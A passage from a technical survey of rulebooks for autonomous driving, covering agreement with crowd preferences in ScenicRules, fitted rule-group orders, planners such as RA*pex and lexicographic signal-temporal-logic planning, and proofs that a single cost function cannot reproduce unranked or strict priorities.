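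$$\frac{s_x}{s_x + s_y}$$

If the eight-to-two vote were the only evidence, the first drive would be four times as strong as the second. With votes on many pairs, the model's strengths are those that best fit all of them, and the stronger drive in each pair counts as the human choice. The resulting ranking orders every pair of drives, so a rulebook that leaves two drives incomparable cannot agree with it on that pair.

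Chang and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with the rulebook from ScenicRules, their benchmark for driving software, and reported the results next to those of the 2021 models. Random guessing would agree with the human preference about half the time.

| Model | Agreement with the human preference |
|---|---|
| ScenicRules rulebook | 80.9% ± 1.8 |
| ScenicRules rulebook with tuned thresholds | 81.8% ± 2.0 |
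| 2021 rulebook combined with a decision tree | 78.4% ± 2.8 |
| 2021 logistic regression | 79.1% ± 2.5 |
| 2021 random forest | 82.3% ± 2.4 |

A rulebook not fitted to the answers came within two percentage points of the random forest, which averages many decision trees trained on the data. This is good evidence that strict priorities can reproduce many of people's preferences. But logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs much as a cost function does, scores about the same, and the ranges overlap. The dataset therefore gives no strong reason to think people judge driving by priorities rather than weights.

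Chang and colleagues attribute a significant part of the remaining disagreement to differences between people. They cite figures from Helou and colleagues showing that the median annotator agreed with the aggregate preference about 84% of the time. This puts the rulebook close to a typical person, but a rulebook could score higher than 84%. If ten people split eight to two on every pair, the average person agrees with the majority 80% of the time, while a rulebook could agree with it every time. Disagreement between people makes close votes hard to predict, but it doesn't explain every pair on which the rulebook and the majority differ.

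Because of limitations in the dataset, Chang and colleagues also left out the rules on progress and comfort, the most contested part of the rulebook. They argue that including these rules would not reduce the agreement because they have the lowest priority. The 2019 result on augmentation implies that this is right for every pair that higher rules already decide. But it leaves open whether people want progress ranked that low, and therefore how long they would want the car to wait behind a double-parked truck.

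### Ranking groups of rules

ScenicRules collects 19 rules and scores each one. Its score for leaving the drivable area adds the part of the car's area that lies outside to the square of the car's distance from the drivable area. The distance term keeps the score growing as the car moves farther away, because the first term stops growing once the whole car is outside.

Nineteen rules allow more than $10^{35}$ different priority structures. Chang and colleagues avoid choosing among these by sorting the rules into seven groups and ranking the groups. They call the result a hierarchical rulebook. If one group outranks another, every rule in it outranks every rule in the other. Inside a group, rules can have equal rank, or those that protect pedestrians and cyclists can come first. The baseline order is:

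| Priority | Group | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety-critical | Prevent direct harm to road users |
| 2 | Road compliance | Keep to the structure of the road |
| 3 | Safety-enhancing | Make traffic safer and smoother where a violation is not immediately dangerous |
| 4 | Social interpretability | Make the car predictable to others |
| 5 | Precautionary | Reduce foreseeable future risks |
| Lowest | Progress, passenger comfort | Reach the destination smoothly |

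The seven groups can be ordered in 5,040 ways, and Chang and colleagues regard their order as a reference that users should adapt. At a busy intersection, hesitation can confuse other drivers, so social interpretability might rank higher. If the car's brakes have weakened, it should keep a greater distance, so the precautionary and safety-enhancing groups become more important.

Small changes in the formulas had uneven effects on the benchmark's results. Chang and colleagues tried three alternatives on the whole dataset, where the original formulas agreed with people on 80.97% of pairs:

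| Change | Agreement | Pairs with a different preference | Pairs with a different deciding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up clearance violations instead of taking the largest | 80.92% | 6 | 1 |
| Sort vehicles into front, left and right by the car's heading instead of its future path | 81.63% | 23 | 251 |
| Require only the car's centre to be on the correct side of the road | 78.95% | 69 | 171 |

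The second change reversed the preference for 23 pairs but changed the deciding rule for 251. In at least 228 pairs, therefore, the preference stayed the same but a different rule decided it. Engineers value rulebooks partly because a rulebook lets them identify the rule that settled a comparison. Agreement with human preferences cannot establish that the rulebook's reason is right, because it tests only which drive people chose.

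### Fitting the order to human preferences

Chang and colleagues also let the data choose the order of the groups. Their algorithm starts from the baseline and repeats these steps:

1. Measure how often the current order agrees with the human preferences.
2. Swap two groups, measure the agreement again, and undo the swap. Do this for every pair of groups.
3. Adopt the swap that gave the largest improvement, or stop if none improved the agreement.

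A more cautious version of the algorithm swaps only neighbouring groups. The researchers fitted a separate order to each scenario in the crowd dataset, always keeping the safety-critical group at the top. Agreement rose to 85.08% with neighbouring swaps and 85.97% with arbitrary ones, and both versions needed only two rounds. Trying every order also gave 85.97%. This was not a demanding test of the algorithm, because with progress and comfort left out and the top group fixed, the remaining four groups have only 24 possible orders.

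The algorithm measures agreement on the same pairs it uses to choose the order, so the higher figures don't predict agreement on new pairs. Agreement on the pairs it uses cannot fall, because every search starts from the baseline and accepts only improvements. An order fitted to one scenario also gives no guidance for a new scenario unless someone can recognize which known scenario the new one resembles.

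The fitted orders are more useful for finding faults in the rulebook. In one scenario, several pedestrians walk up close to the car. The baseline ranks a lane change higher, because clearance belongs to the safety-enhancing group, which has priority over social interpretability. Most annotators wanted the car to hold its course, since the pedestrians had closed the distance. The algorithm therefore moved social interpretability above safety-enhancing. Chang and colleagues suggest that a rulebook might avoid such errors by distinguishing violations that the car causes from those that others cause. The 2019 collision experiment similarly separated at-fault collisions from those caused by third parties.

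Swapping groups is not priority refinement, because it reverses existing priorities. Suppose one trajectory in the pedestrian scenario holds its course and passes 40 cm too close, while another keeps the full distance but makes an abrupt lane change. The lane change is strictly better under the baseline but strictly worse after the swap. A regulator who had published the baseline could no longer conclude that the car's optimal trajectories are also optimal under the public rulebook.

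Swapping two neighbouring groups in the priority order reverses only one priority, but swapping distant groups reverses several. Swapping the second and fifth of five groups reverses the priority between them and also the priority between each of them and the two groups in the middle, which makes five of the ten priorities among the groups.

If the public rulebook ranked only the safety-critical group above the other four and left those four unranked, every order that the algorithm could choose in this experiment would be a legitimate refinement, but the public rulebook would decide fewer cases.

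Tuning thresholds can also change the ranking of trajectories, even though the order of the rules stays the same. Chang and colleagues went through the rules from highest priority to lowest and kept the threshold values that best matched people's judgments. If this raises a clearance threshold from 1 m to 1.5 m, trajectories that pass at 1.2 m and 1.4 m no longer tie on clearance. The difference can then override a preference set by a lower-priority rule.

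### Simulated drives in ScenicRules

The benchmark's scenarios are programs in Scenic, a language for describing traffic scenes. A program specifies a kind of scene, such as an oncoming car turning left across the test car's path, and gives ranges for quantities such as speed and braking force. Each run draws values from those ranges, so one program produces many different drives.

Chang and colleagues selected 200 programs for common traffic. They encoded each possible scene as a list of manoeuvres and positions, which gave 1,616 scenes with two other vehicles and 3,232 with two vehicles and a pedestrian. From each set they chose 100 scenes by repeatedly adding the one least like those already chosen. Every remaining scene differs from a chosen one in at most two entries.

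Another 27 programs reproduce near-accidents from autonomous-vehicle collision reports published by California's Department of Motor Vehicles. The researchers summarized each report in a paragraph, and the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash turned each summary into a program in about 30 seconds. Most programs needed only minor corrections.

They tested two simple systems. One follows a given path by continually correcting its deviation. The other is a policy from the MetaDrive simulator that learned to drive by trial and error, through reinforcement learning. For each program, a search algorithm chose 30 sets of values, using the results of earlier runs to look for violations, for a total of 6,810 simulated drives per system.

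The benchmark reports the average error value, which adds up the weights of the rules a drive breaks. Chang and colleagues scale it so that 0 means the drive broke no rules and 1 means it broke all of them.

| Scenes | Path follower: error value | Path follower: drives with a violation | Learned policy: error value | Learned policy: drives with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | 0.127 | 76.6% | 0.134 | 96.9% |
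| Common, with pedestrians | 0.124 | 86.4% | 0.161 | 97.7% |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | 0.470 | 99.3% | 0.252 | 96.5% |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | 0.265 | 98.0% | 0.105 | 92.7% |

The path follower has a lower error value than the learned policy in common traffic but a higher one in near-accidents. The percentages are not failure rates for ordinary driving, because the search was designed to find rule violations and a drive counts as a failure even if it breaks only one minor rule. The benchmark can make simple systems fail in many ways. In the common scenes with pedestrians, for example, the learned policy broke 350 different combinations of rules. Chang and colleagues leave tests of more advanced systems to future work.

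Averaging the error values across drives weakens the rule priorities. If every rule has its own rank, the top rule carries about half of the total weight and the second about a quarter, so an average of 0.25 can mean that half the drives broke only the top rule or that all of them broke only the second. Lesser violations cannot add up to a greater one within a single drive, but they can across drives once the values are averaged. The error value also ignores severity, so a touch at walking pace and a crash at full speed count equally against the collision rule. To compare two systems, listing the share of drives that break each rule, in order of priority, would follow the rulebook more closely.

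### Where the priorities come from

Even when a rulebook matches people's preferences, a safety engineer may be unable to find out why it contains a particular priority. Salem and colleagues, most of them at the Technical University of Braunschweig, argue that specifying a car's behaviour always involves assumptions and trade-offs. They say developers should write these down, because an unstated assumption can make the specified behaviour unsafe.

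Their example is a car approaching a marked pedestrian crossing. The law requires it to stop for someone who wants to cross, but the developers also have to decide what it should do if the person steps into the road beside the crossing. They might assume that an adult would wait for the car to pass, whereas a child might think the crossing gives them priority anywhere nearby. Passengers may want the car to stop only when a collision is imminent, while pedestrians may want it to slow down early.

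Salem and colleagues propose recording such decisions in an ontology, a machine-readable description of concepts and the relations between them. The ontology lists the manoeuvres open to the car in a scenario and links each one to its sources, such as a paragraph of the traffic code. A program can then check the specification for contradictions, and an engineer can trace a behaviour back to the need it serves. They treat a behaviour specification as something developers create at design time, and distinguish this from a robot using an ontology to make decisions as it operates.

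Their argument about behaviour specifications in general exposes a gap in rulebooks. The formal definition contains rules and priorities but not the reasons for them. A planner can use a ranking of clearance above lane keeping to choose a trajectory without knowing the reasons for it, but a safety engineer needs to know who decided on the ranking, which law or survey supports it, and whether it was meant to cover a motorway at night. The same questions apply to the thresholds. Xiao and colleagues determined their clearance distances empirically, and the tuned values in ScenicRules come from the preferences of a crowd, which have a very different authority from a traffic code.

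A defender can answer that a rulebook is also a design-time document. Collin and colleagues propose it as the functional specification from which the safety process starts, and it links the car's behaviour to what its designers intended. Because each rule is one function and each priority is one relation, developers can justify each item separately by citing a source. With a cost function, they would have to justify the weights together, since each weight matters only in relation to the others. Refinement also lets a manufacturer list its own additions separately from the regulator's priorities.

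This answer shows that rulebooks are compatible with traceable documentation, but not that a rulebook supplies it. The formalism doesn't require a source for a priority, so two companies could use identical rulebooks and only one be able to explain its rulebook to a court. The pedestrians who walked up to the car illustrate both points. The clearance rule was written as if the car were responsible for every gap, and nobody noticed until the annotators disagreed. The fault was then easy to find in the rulebook because a single priority had decided the comparison.

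### Motional's use of rulebooks

The public evidence on industrial use is older than the latest research. Censi and colleagues stated in 2019 that nuTonomy's cars used the formalism. The author biographies in the longer 2021 paper by Xiao and colleagues show that Motional then had a "Rulebooks team", which included Noushin Mehdipour and Anne Collin. Aptiv calls rulebooks a critical element of its approach to automated driving, but on an undated page that describes its own work, not Motional's.

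More recent evidence points to universities. Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn, who co-wrote both the 2019 paper and the crowd study, is now at Iowa State University and co-wrote ScenicRules. Mehdipour co-wrote a 2024 paper on nuPlan, a benchmark for driving software that, according to Chang and colleagues, weights its objectives instead of ranking them by priority. A benchmark for other people's planners is weak evidence of what a company runs in its own cars. None of these sources establishes whether Motional's cars use a rulebook in 2026.

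## From 2020: finding the best trajectory under a rulebook

Judging a finished drive only requires comparing it with others, but a car also has to plan the drive. Censi and colleagues described what a planner should return under a rulebook, said little about how it should search, and left that to existing planners. Later researchers worked on the search. Much of the difficulty arises because a rulebook can leave the priority between some rules unspecified, and a planner that respects this may have to keep track of an enormous number of trajectories.

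### How many trajectories can be optimal

If $S$ is the set of available trajectories, the optimal ones form the set

$$P = \{x \in S : \text{no } y \in S \text{ satisfies } y < x\}$$

In the obstacle example, $P$ contained $b$, which stayed in the lane, and $c$, which crossed the boundary.

Finding one member of $P$ is easy if the planner already has a list of candidates. The planner goes through the list once, keeping one trajectory and replacing it whenever the next is strictly better. The trajectory it has at the end is optimal. If a rejected candidate were strictly better than the final trajectory, then by transitivity it would also be strictly better than the trajectory the planner had when it rejected that candidate, so the planner would have switched. A thousand candidates need 999 comparisons.

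Many planners have no such list. They search a graph of states, where a state might be a position, heading and speed, and each edge is a short motion from one state to another. A trajectory is a path through the graph. Every edge has one score per rule, and each rule's scores add up along the path. Even a small graph can contain far too many paths to list, and a large share of them can be optimal.

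Suppose a road consists of 20 stretches, and the car can drive each one in two ways, one that breaks only rule A and one that breaks only rule B. Neither rule has priority over the other. The violation costs 1 point on the first stretch and doubles on each stretch after that. Every route then has the same total over both rules, 1,048,575 points, and no two routes split it in the same way. Of any two routes, the one with fewer points for A has more for B, so neither is better than the other. All $2^{20}$ routes, more than a million, are therefore optimal, although the graph has only 21 junctions and 40 edges.

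The doubling makes this an extreme case, but exponential growth in the worst case is a known property of search with several objectives. Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues note that it also applies to rulebooks. If rule A had priority over rule B, the only optimal route would be the one that breaks just B.

A total order also reduces the computation needed for the search. If two partial routes reach the same junction, any continuation adds the same scores to both, so the better one stays better. The planner can keep one score list per junction and discard the rest, as an ordinary shortest-path algorithm does with distances. *Hierarchical Multiobjective Shortest Path Problems* (2021), by Slutsky, Yershov, Wongpiromsarn and Frazzoli, studies this setting, and Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues cite it for strict priority orderings. If some priorities are missing, the planner must keep every partial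 route that no other route to the same junction beats.

### Refining to a total order

Developers usually simplify the problem by adding priorities until the rules form a total order, as nuTonomy's did. The planner then finds the lowest achievable score on the top rule. Among the trajectories with that score, it finds the lowest score on the second rule, and so on.

Because this is a priority refinement, any trajectory the planner finds is also optimal under the original rulebook. But some trajectories that are optimal under it are not optimal under any total order.

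Suppose lane keeping and clearance are incomparable rules, and each violation is scored in tens of centimetres. The car can stay in its lane and pass 30 cm too close, for scores of (0, 3). It can cross the line by 30 cm and leave full clearance, for (3, 0). Or it can cross by 10 cm and pass 10 cm too close, for (1, 1). All three are optimal. If the planner ranks lane keeping first, it picks (0, 3), and if it ranks clearance first, it picks (3, 0). It never picks (1, 1) under either order, although many people would.

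A planner that ranks the two rules equally and adds their scores picks the compromise, with a total of 2 against 3 and 3. If the obstacle stuck out further in the middle of the manoeuvre, the compromise might score (2, 2). It would still be optimal, because each alternative is worse on one rule.

| Trajectory | Sum | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 3) | 3 | 9 |
| (3, 0) | 3 | 9 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 8 |

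No positive weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ make the weighted sum choose the compromise. The compromise scores $2w_1 + 2w_2$, and the extremes score $3w_2$ and $3w_1$. To win or tie, the compromise would need a total no higher than either extreme. Adding the two conditions gives $4(w_1 + w_2) \leq 3(w_1 + w_2)$, which is impossible. The sum of squares does pick the compromise, as it did in the earlier example of merging two rules. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* also notes that weighted sums cannot reach the non-convex parts of the Pareto front, where the best trade-offs lie behind the straight line between their neighbours.

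Some merger can select any optimal trajectory from a finite set. If the trajectory has scores $(a, b)$, the function

$$f(r_1, r_2) = \max(r_1 - a,\ r_2 - b) + \epsilon\,(r_1 + r_2)$$

rises strictly with both scores, and a constant can keep it from going negative. The first term is zero for the chosen trajectory. It is positive for every trajectory with different scores, because each of those is worse on at least one rule. With a small enough $\epsilon$, the chosen trajectory wins. But an engineer has to know $a$ and $b$ to write the function down, so this proves that the trajectory is reachable and gives no way of finding it.

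How much the shortcut misses depends on how many priorities the rulebook leaves open. A set of $k$ rules with no priorities among them allows $k!$ total orders, and each order yields one list of scores. In the graph above, two orders would find 2 of the million optimal routes. The shortcut is enough for a car that needs one acceptable trajectory, but it is a poor way to learn which compromises a rulebook permits.

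### Relaxing rules from the lowest priority upwards

A graph contains only a finite set of motions, but Xiao and colleagues used a continuous model of the car. Its seven variables include the distance travelled along the lane, the sideways offset, the speed and the steering angle. At each moment the controller sets the jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) and the steering acceleration. It tries to keep both small while staying close to the lane's centre line and to a desired speed.

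The controller enforces rules through control barrier functions. Let $b$ be the margin by which the car satisfies a rule, such as the gap to a pedestrian minus the required gap. In the simplest case, the controller may only choose inputs that satisfy

$$\dot b + \alpha b \geq 0$$

where $\dot b$ is the rate at which the margin changes. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 per second, a margin of 6 m may shrink by at most 3 m/s, a margin of 2 m by at most 1 m/s, and a margin of zero not at all. A car that starts out compliant therefore stays compliant, as long as some permitted input satisfies the condition. Because the car's inputs affect a gap only indirectly, through acceleration and speed, Xiao and colleagues use a higher-order version that applies the same limit to successive rates of change.

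The method needs margins that change smoothly, and the distance between two rectangles does not, because the nearest point can jump from a corner to an edge. Xiao and colleagues cover each vehicle's rectangle with equal discs and keep the discs apart. For a rectangle of width $W$ and length $L$ covered by $z$ discs, the radius is

$$\sqrt{(W/2)^2 + (L/2z)^2}$$

Three discs covering a car 2 m wide and 5 m long have a radius of 1.30 m, so they stick out 30 cm on each side. Five discs stick out 12 cm but add more conditions, one for every pair of discs. The covering is conservative, so a car that would just fit through a gap can count as too wide for it.

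In each short time step, the conditions are linear in the inputs, so the controller solves a quadratic program, a standard type of optimization problem. This usually took less than 0.01 seconds in Matlab.

When the controller cannot satisfy every rule, it gives up whole classes of equal-ranked rules, according to these steps:

1. List every possible set of classes, ordered by the highest class each set contains. With classes 1 (lowest), 2 and 3, the list runs: none, {1}, {2}, {1, 2}, {3}, {1, 3}, {2, 3}, {1, 2, 3}.
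2. Take the first set and enforce every rule outside it strictly. Allow violations of the rules inside it, but add a penalty that grows with the square of the violation.
3. Run the controller through the whole scene. If every time step has a solution, stop and return the trajectory. Otherwise, move on to the next set and start the scene again.

The list follows the order of binary counting, with class 1 as the last digit. This order guarantees that the controller never gives up class 3 if giving up classes 1 and 2 is enough. The number of sets doubles with each class, so ten classes could require 1,024 attempts.

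The simulations covered three street scenes, and the controller could not satisfy all eight rules at once in any of them. In the first, the car could not keep the required distance from both a moving and a parked vehicle without dropping below the minimum speed. In every scene, giving up the minimum speed, the lowest-priority class, was enough to satisfy the other rules.

| Scene | Classes given up | Minimum-speed score | Lane-keeping score |
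|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lowest | 0.539 | 0 |
| 2 | lowest | 0.646 | 0 |
| 2 | lowest two | 0.111 | 0.124 |
| 3 | lowest | stops behind the parked vehicle | 0 |
| 3 | lowest two | 0.359 | 0.058 |

The second and fourth rows show the trajectories that the priorities require. The rows below them show how the scores would change if the car left its lane modestly. In the second scene, doing so cut the minimum-speed score to about a sixth, but the rulebook still ranks the slow trajectory higher because lane keeping has priority over speed.

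The first set of rules that the procedure can give up to find a trajectory does not always lead to the best one by the paper's own comparison. Suppose the rulebook includes the paper's suggested goal rule, which rules out stopping behind a parked vehicle, and the lane is too narrow for the car to pass without leaving it. The minimum speed is 10 m/s, and the required gap is 1 m plus 0.1 m for every metre per second. The procedure tries giving up lane keeping alone, and the car passes at 10 m/s with a gap of 2 m. If it had also given up the minimum speed, the car could have slowed to 5 m/s, needed a gap of only 1.5 m, and crossed the line by half a metre less. Lane keeping ranks above minimum speed, so the slower trajectory is better, but the procedure has already stopped.

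The short time steps cause a different error. The longer paper, *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, calls the step-by-step optimization myopic and notes that tracking the centre line aggressively can leave a later step without a solution. The controller would then give up a rule even though some trajectory satisfied it. Xiao and colleagues reduce the risk by tuning the tracking parameters, which is practical because this version runs offline.

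In the online version, the car uses only what its sensors detect. It plans over a longer stretch of time, follows the start of the plan and then plans again. A rule about pedestrians adds conditions only when the car has detected a pedestrian. Each step takes more computation, but the car doesn't have to replay a whole scene for each set of classes in turn.

### Searching without a total order

The methods above all need a full ranking of the rules or of their classes. RA\*pex, the 2026 search algorithm of Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues, works with any rulebook. It returns a set of trajectories rather than a single one, and the set contains an approximate substitute for every optimal trajectory.

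The definition of a substitute loosens the 2019 comparison. Each rule $r_j$ gets a tolerance $\varepsilon_j$, such as 0.1 for 10%. Trajectory $x$ approximately dominates $y$ if, for every rule with $r_j(x) > (1+\varepsilon_j)\,r_j(y)$, there is a higher-priority rule with

$$r_i(x) < (1+\varepsilon_i)\,r_i(y)$$

With all tolerances at zero, this is the 2019 definition. Positive tolerances allow small losses. They also let a higher rule count as compensation when $x$ is worse on it by no more than the tolerance.

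That second loosening looks odd, and Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues considered requiring a real improvement on the higher rule, but they rejected this because of how the algorithm works. RA\*pex, like its predecessor A\*pex, groups similar partial paths that end at the same state. If two paths score (10, 21) and (11, 20) on two unranked rules, the algorithm stores one of them as a representative, together with a summary (10, 20) made of the lowest score on each rule. With a 10% tolerance, (10, 21) is close enough to the summary to represent both paths.

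The bundling is sound only if a representative that approximately dominates the summary also approximately dominates every path that the summary is at least as good as. The stricter definition does not guarantee this. For example, suppose the first of three rules ranks above the other two, all tolerances are 100%, and the representative is (3, 4, 2), the summary (2, 2, 2) and the path (4, 1, 1). The representative is within double the summary on every rule, and the summary beats the path on the first rule. But the representative's 4 on the second rule is more than double the path's 1, and its 3 on the first rule is not below half of the path's 4, so it cannot replace the path under the stricter definition. Under the adopted definition, the 3 only has to be below 8, double the path's 4, so the representative can replace the path.

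This makes the guarantee weak for lower rules once a higher one is broken. Suppose an optimal trajectory scores (1, 1) on two ranked rules. With a 10% tolerance, a trajectory that scores (1.05, 1,000,000) is an acceptable substitute, because any second score is allowed when the first is below 1.1. The problem disappears when the optimal trajectory fully satisfies the higher rule. Since 10% of zero is zero, the substitute must also score zero on that rule and be within 10% on the next rule down. The approximation therefore works well in ordinary traffic, where the safety rules usually score zero. The guarantee is weakest in situations such as an unavoidable collision, where every trajectory breaks a high rule.

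### Why the usual speed-up fails

Most of the work in this kind of search is checking whether a new partial path is worse than one already explored at the same state. Ordinary multi-objective search explores paths in order of their first score, so every earlier path is at least as good on that score as the new one. Each check can therefore skip the first score and compare only the others.

Under a rulebook, it also matters whether the earlier path is strictly better on the first score or only equal. Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues show this with three paths and a first rule that ranks above two others:

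| Path | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| $y$ | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| $z$ | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Paths $x$ and $y$ have the same scores on rules 2 and 3, so a check that ignored rule 1, the top rule, would treat them alike. But $x$ beats $z$ because it is better on rule 1. Path $y$ ties with $z$ on rule 1 and is worse on rule 3, so $y$ and $z$ are incomparable.

RA\*pex restores the saving by keeping two lists of explored paths at each state. The first holds paths that tie with the new path on rule 1, so the check compares only the other rules. The second holds paths that are strictly better on rule 1. That advantage outweighs any loss on the rules ranked below rule 1, so the check skips rule 1 and those rules and compares only the rest. In the example no rules remain, so the algorithm can discard the new path at once. When the score on rule 1 rises at a state, the algorithm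 moves the tied paths to the second list.

This saves more comparisons when more rules rank below the first. On road maps with four rules, RA\*pex was up to 17 times as fast with this technique as without it.

### Measured speed-ups

Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues ran their tests on a laptop, with a limit of five minutes per problem. They used a road map of the San Francisco Bay Area with 321,270 states and 794,830 edges. They tested 25 start-goal pairs and also generated random graphs of increasing size. They mainly compared their method with an exact algorithm by Wongpiromsarn, Slutsky and Frazzoli that finds every optimal score list under a rulebook.

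| Task | Graph and rules | Rival | Result for RA\*pex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate, no priorities | road map, 3 rules | A\*pex | at most 1.5 times as slow |
| Exact | random graphs, 1 rule above 2 | exact algorithm | over 100 times as fast on the largest graphs |
| Exact | road map, 1 rule above 3 | exact algorithm | solved all but the 3 largest problems; the rival solved none |
| Approximate, 1% tolerance | random graphs, 4 rules | exact algorithm with an added tolerance check | over 10 times as fast, up to 16 times |

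The paper's headline advantage of more than two orders of magnitude matches the results for the exact searches, but the advantage is about 10 to 16 times when both algorithms may approximate. The rival algorithm also returns only optimal trajectories, which RA\*pex does not guarantee.

These experiments do not yet test driving, because the edges of the map are stretches of road and the fourth score on each edge is a random 0 or 1. Searches that explored up to 100,000 nodes took under five seconds, and those that explored up to a million took about a minute, but a car in traffic has to replan several times a second. The method also requires scores that add up along a path. A clearance rule that adds up the shortfall over time would meet this requirement, but the graded rule in the 2019 overtaking experiment would not, because it uses the smallest distance to the vehicle.

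RA\*pex also returns many trajectories, but a car needs only one. It may be best suited to the design stage, where an engineer could look through the trajectories, see which compromises the rulebook still allows, and decide which priorities to add.

### Packing ranked rules into one number

For driving, researchers have mostly kept the total order and tried to solve it faster. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* describes a planner that does this without solving a separate problem for each rule. Signal temporal logic measures how far a trajectory breaks a formula. The planner also avoids a known problem with strict priorities, under which violation scores of (3.005, 100) beat (3.006, 2) because a tiny difference on the first rule outweighs a large one on the second.

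The method rounds each rule's score to one of a few steps, where lower is better, and packs the steps into one whole number. In the running example, a car meets a broken-down vehicle, and the rules, in order of priority, are collision avoidance (0 or 1), progress (0 to 6) and lane keeping (0 to 3). The packed score is 32 times the collision step, plus 4 times the progress step, plus the lane step. A trajectory that passes the vehicle and returns to its lane has steps (0, 1, 1) and scores 5. One that stays in its lane but makes little progress has steps (0, 5, 0) and scores 20, and one that collides has steps (1, 4, 0) and scores 48. Lane keeping adds at most 3, which is less than the 4 for one progress step, and the two rules together add at most $6 \times 4 + 3 = 27$, which is less than the 32 for a collision. The packed numbers therefore rank trajectories exactly as the rounded rules do.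 A solver then samples many control inputs, favours those with low scores and gradually narrows its sampling around them.

The planner ran with 12 rules on 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios from the CommonRoad benchmark. It took 0.38 seconds on average, while solving rule by rule with the same solver took 4.9 seconds. The rule-by-rule version also found no solution in 51.3% of scenarios, because it had to discard every sample that missed the best score already found on a higher rule. When it succeeded, its solutions were nearly identical in quality to the planner's. The failures come more from combining rule-by-rule planning with random sampling than from rule-by-rule planning in general.

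The speed depends on the rules forming a total order and on engineers setting the range of each rule's steps by hand. Rounding can reverse a preference. If two trajectories fall into the same progress step, the one with better lane keeping ranks higher, even if the other makes slightly more progress. The solver cannot guarantee the best trajectory with a finite number of samples. The experiments scored collisions only as 0 or 1, which ignores severity, though the method allows finer steps.

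The planner also assumes that other vehicles keep their current velocity, and it evaluates only that predicted future, not the risk across several. It looks three seconds ahead but carries out only the first 0.2 seconds of each plan. Computing each plan took 0.38 seconds on a workstation processor, so the planner ran at about half the speed needed for real time. Its developers have not yet tested it on a real vehicle.

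## From 2021: how a rulebook differs from a single cost function

The planner that packs its rounded scores into one whole number minimizes a single cost function that ranks trajectories exactly as the rounded rules do. This works because the planner's rules form a total order and their scores come in a few coarse steps. Rulebooks in general are more than a careful way of choosing weights, because a single cost cannot reproduce a rulebook that leaves some priorities unspecified, and it cannot fully reproduce strict priorities when scores are continuous.

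### One number ranks every pair

A cost function assigns each trajectory a number, so it ranks or ties every pair and cannot leave two trajectories incomparable. In the obstacle example, $b$ stayed in its lane but passed too close, while $c$ and $d$ crossed the boundary. The rulebook left $b$ incomparable with both $c$ and $d$, and ranked $c$ above $d$ because $c$ was shorter. A cost function would have to make $b$ better than, worse than or equal to each of the other two.

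Suppose trajectories $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are 30, 38, 40 and 42 m long. The cost function adds 1,000 for blockage, 1 for too little clearance, $w$ for touching the lane boundary and 0.03 for each metre of length. Trajectory $a$ always ranks last, with a cost above 1,000.

| Lane weight | Cost of $b$ | Cost of $c$ | Cost of $d$ | Trajectories, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w = 1$ | 2.14 | 2.20 | 2.26 | $b$, $c$, $d$ |
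| $w = 0.9$ | 2.14 | 2.10 | 2.16 | $c$, $b$, $d$ |
| $w = 0.5$ | 2.14 | 1.70 | 1.76 | $c$, $d$, $b$ |

All three rankings keep the rulebook's four strict preferences, and each adds two that the rulebook does not contain. A regulator who published any of these functions would settle a question that the rulebook leaves to manufacturers. The ranking at $w = 0.9$ does not follow from a total order of the four rules. It places $b$ above $d$ because $b$ is 4 m shorter, which outweighs $d$'s net advantage of 0.1 on clearance and lane keeping, although path length ranks below both.

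A set of cost functions can express rankings that a single function cannot. The regulator could publish one function that puts clearance above lane keeping and another that reverses them, and declare one trajectory better than another only if both functions agree. This reproduces the original ranking of the four trajectories. Ten rules with no priorities between them would need ten functions, each with a different rule ranked first. But such a set is a rulebook in another notation, and a planner that minimizes one number still has to pick one of the functions.

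Strict priorities cause a second problem. Censi and colleagues let engineers merge rules of equal rank into one score, but adding the scores of two rules can reverse a preference when one rule has strict priority over the other.

### No formula for strict priority between continuous scores

Take two rules, one with strict priority over the other, and suppose the higher one can give any score between 0 and 1. The rulebook then ranks pairs of scores lexicographically. No function that returns a single real number ranks them the same way. Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues (2024), in *Lexicographic Descent*, cite the economist Gérard Debreu for this result, which he published in 1954. The argument assumes that such a function $f$ exists, with lower values for better trajectories, and derives a contradiction:

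1. For any score $s$ on the higher rule, $(s, 0)$ is better than $(s, 1)$, so $f(s, 0) < f(s, 1)$. There is a gap between these two values.
2. If $s < t$, then $(s, 1)$ is better than $(t, 0)$, so $f(s, 1) < f(t, 0)$. The whole gap for $s$ lies below the gap for $t$, and the two do not overlap.
3. Every gap contains a fraction, meaning a ratio of two whole numbers. Choose one from each gap. Because the gaps do not overlap, different values of $s$ get different fractions.
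4. Mathematicians can arrange all fractions in one endless list, so the values of $s$ could be listed too. But no list contains every real number between 0 and 1, so $f$ cannot exist.

The argument places no condition on $f$, so it rules out every formula and not only weighted sums. It also needs just two scores on the lower rule, which means that a yes-or-no rule below a continuous one is enough to cause the problem. The opposite arrangement is harmless. If the higher rule counts collisions and the lower one measures delay, the cost

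$$r_1 + \frac{r_2}{1 + r_2}$$

ranks trajectories correctly, because the second term stays below 1 however long the delay.

A suitable cost function always exists on a computer, which stores only finitely many different scores, but it would be of little use to most planners. Penlington and colleagues note that exact representations, where they exist, are in general discontinuous, and gradient-based solvers need smooth functions. Some researchers have tried infinitesimal weights, which are positive yet smaller than any ordinary positive number, but the extra computation and numerical instability have limited their use.

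### How large the weights have to be

A weighted sum can enforce the rules' priorities when the scores are bounded and any two different scores on a rule differ by at least some minimum step. Rule 1 has the highest priority and rule $N$ the lowest. Let $M_i$ be the largest score on rule $i$, $\delta_i$ the smallest difference between two different scores on it, and $C(x) = \sum_i w_i r_i(x)$ the cost.

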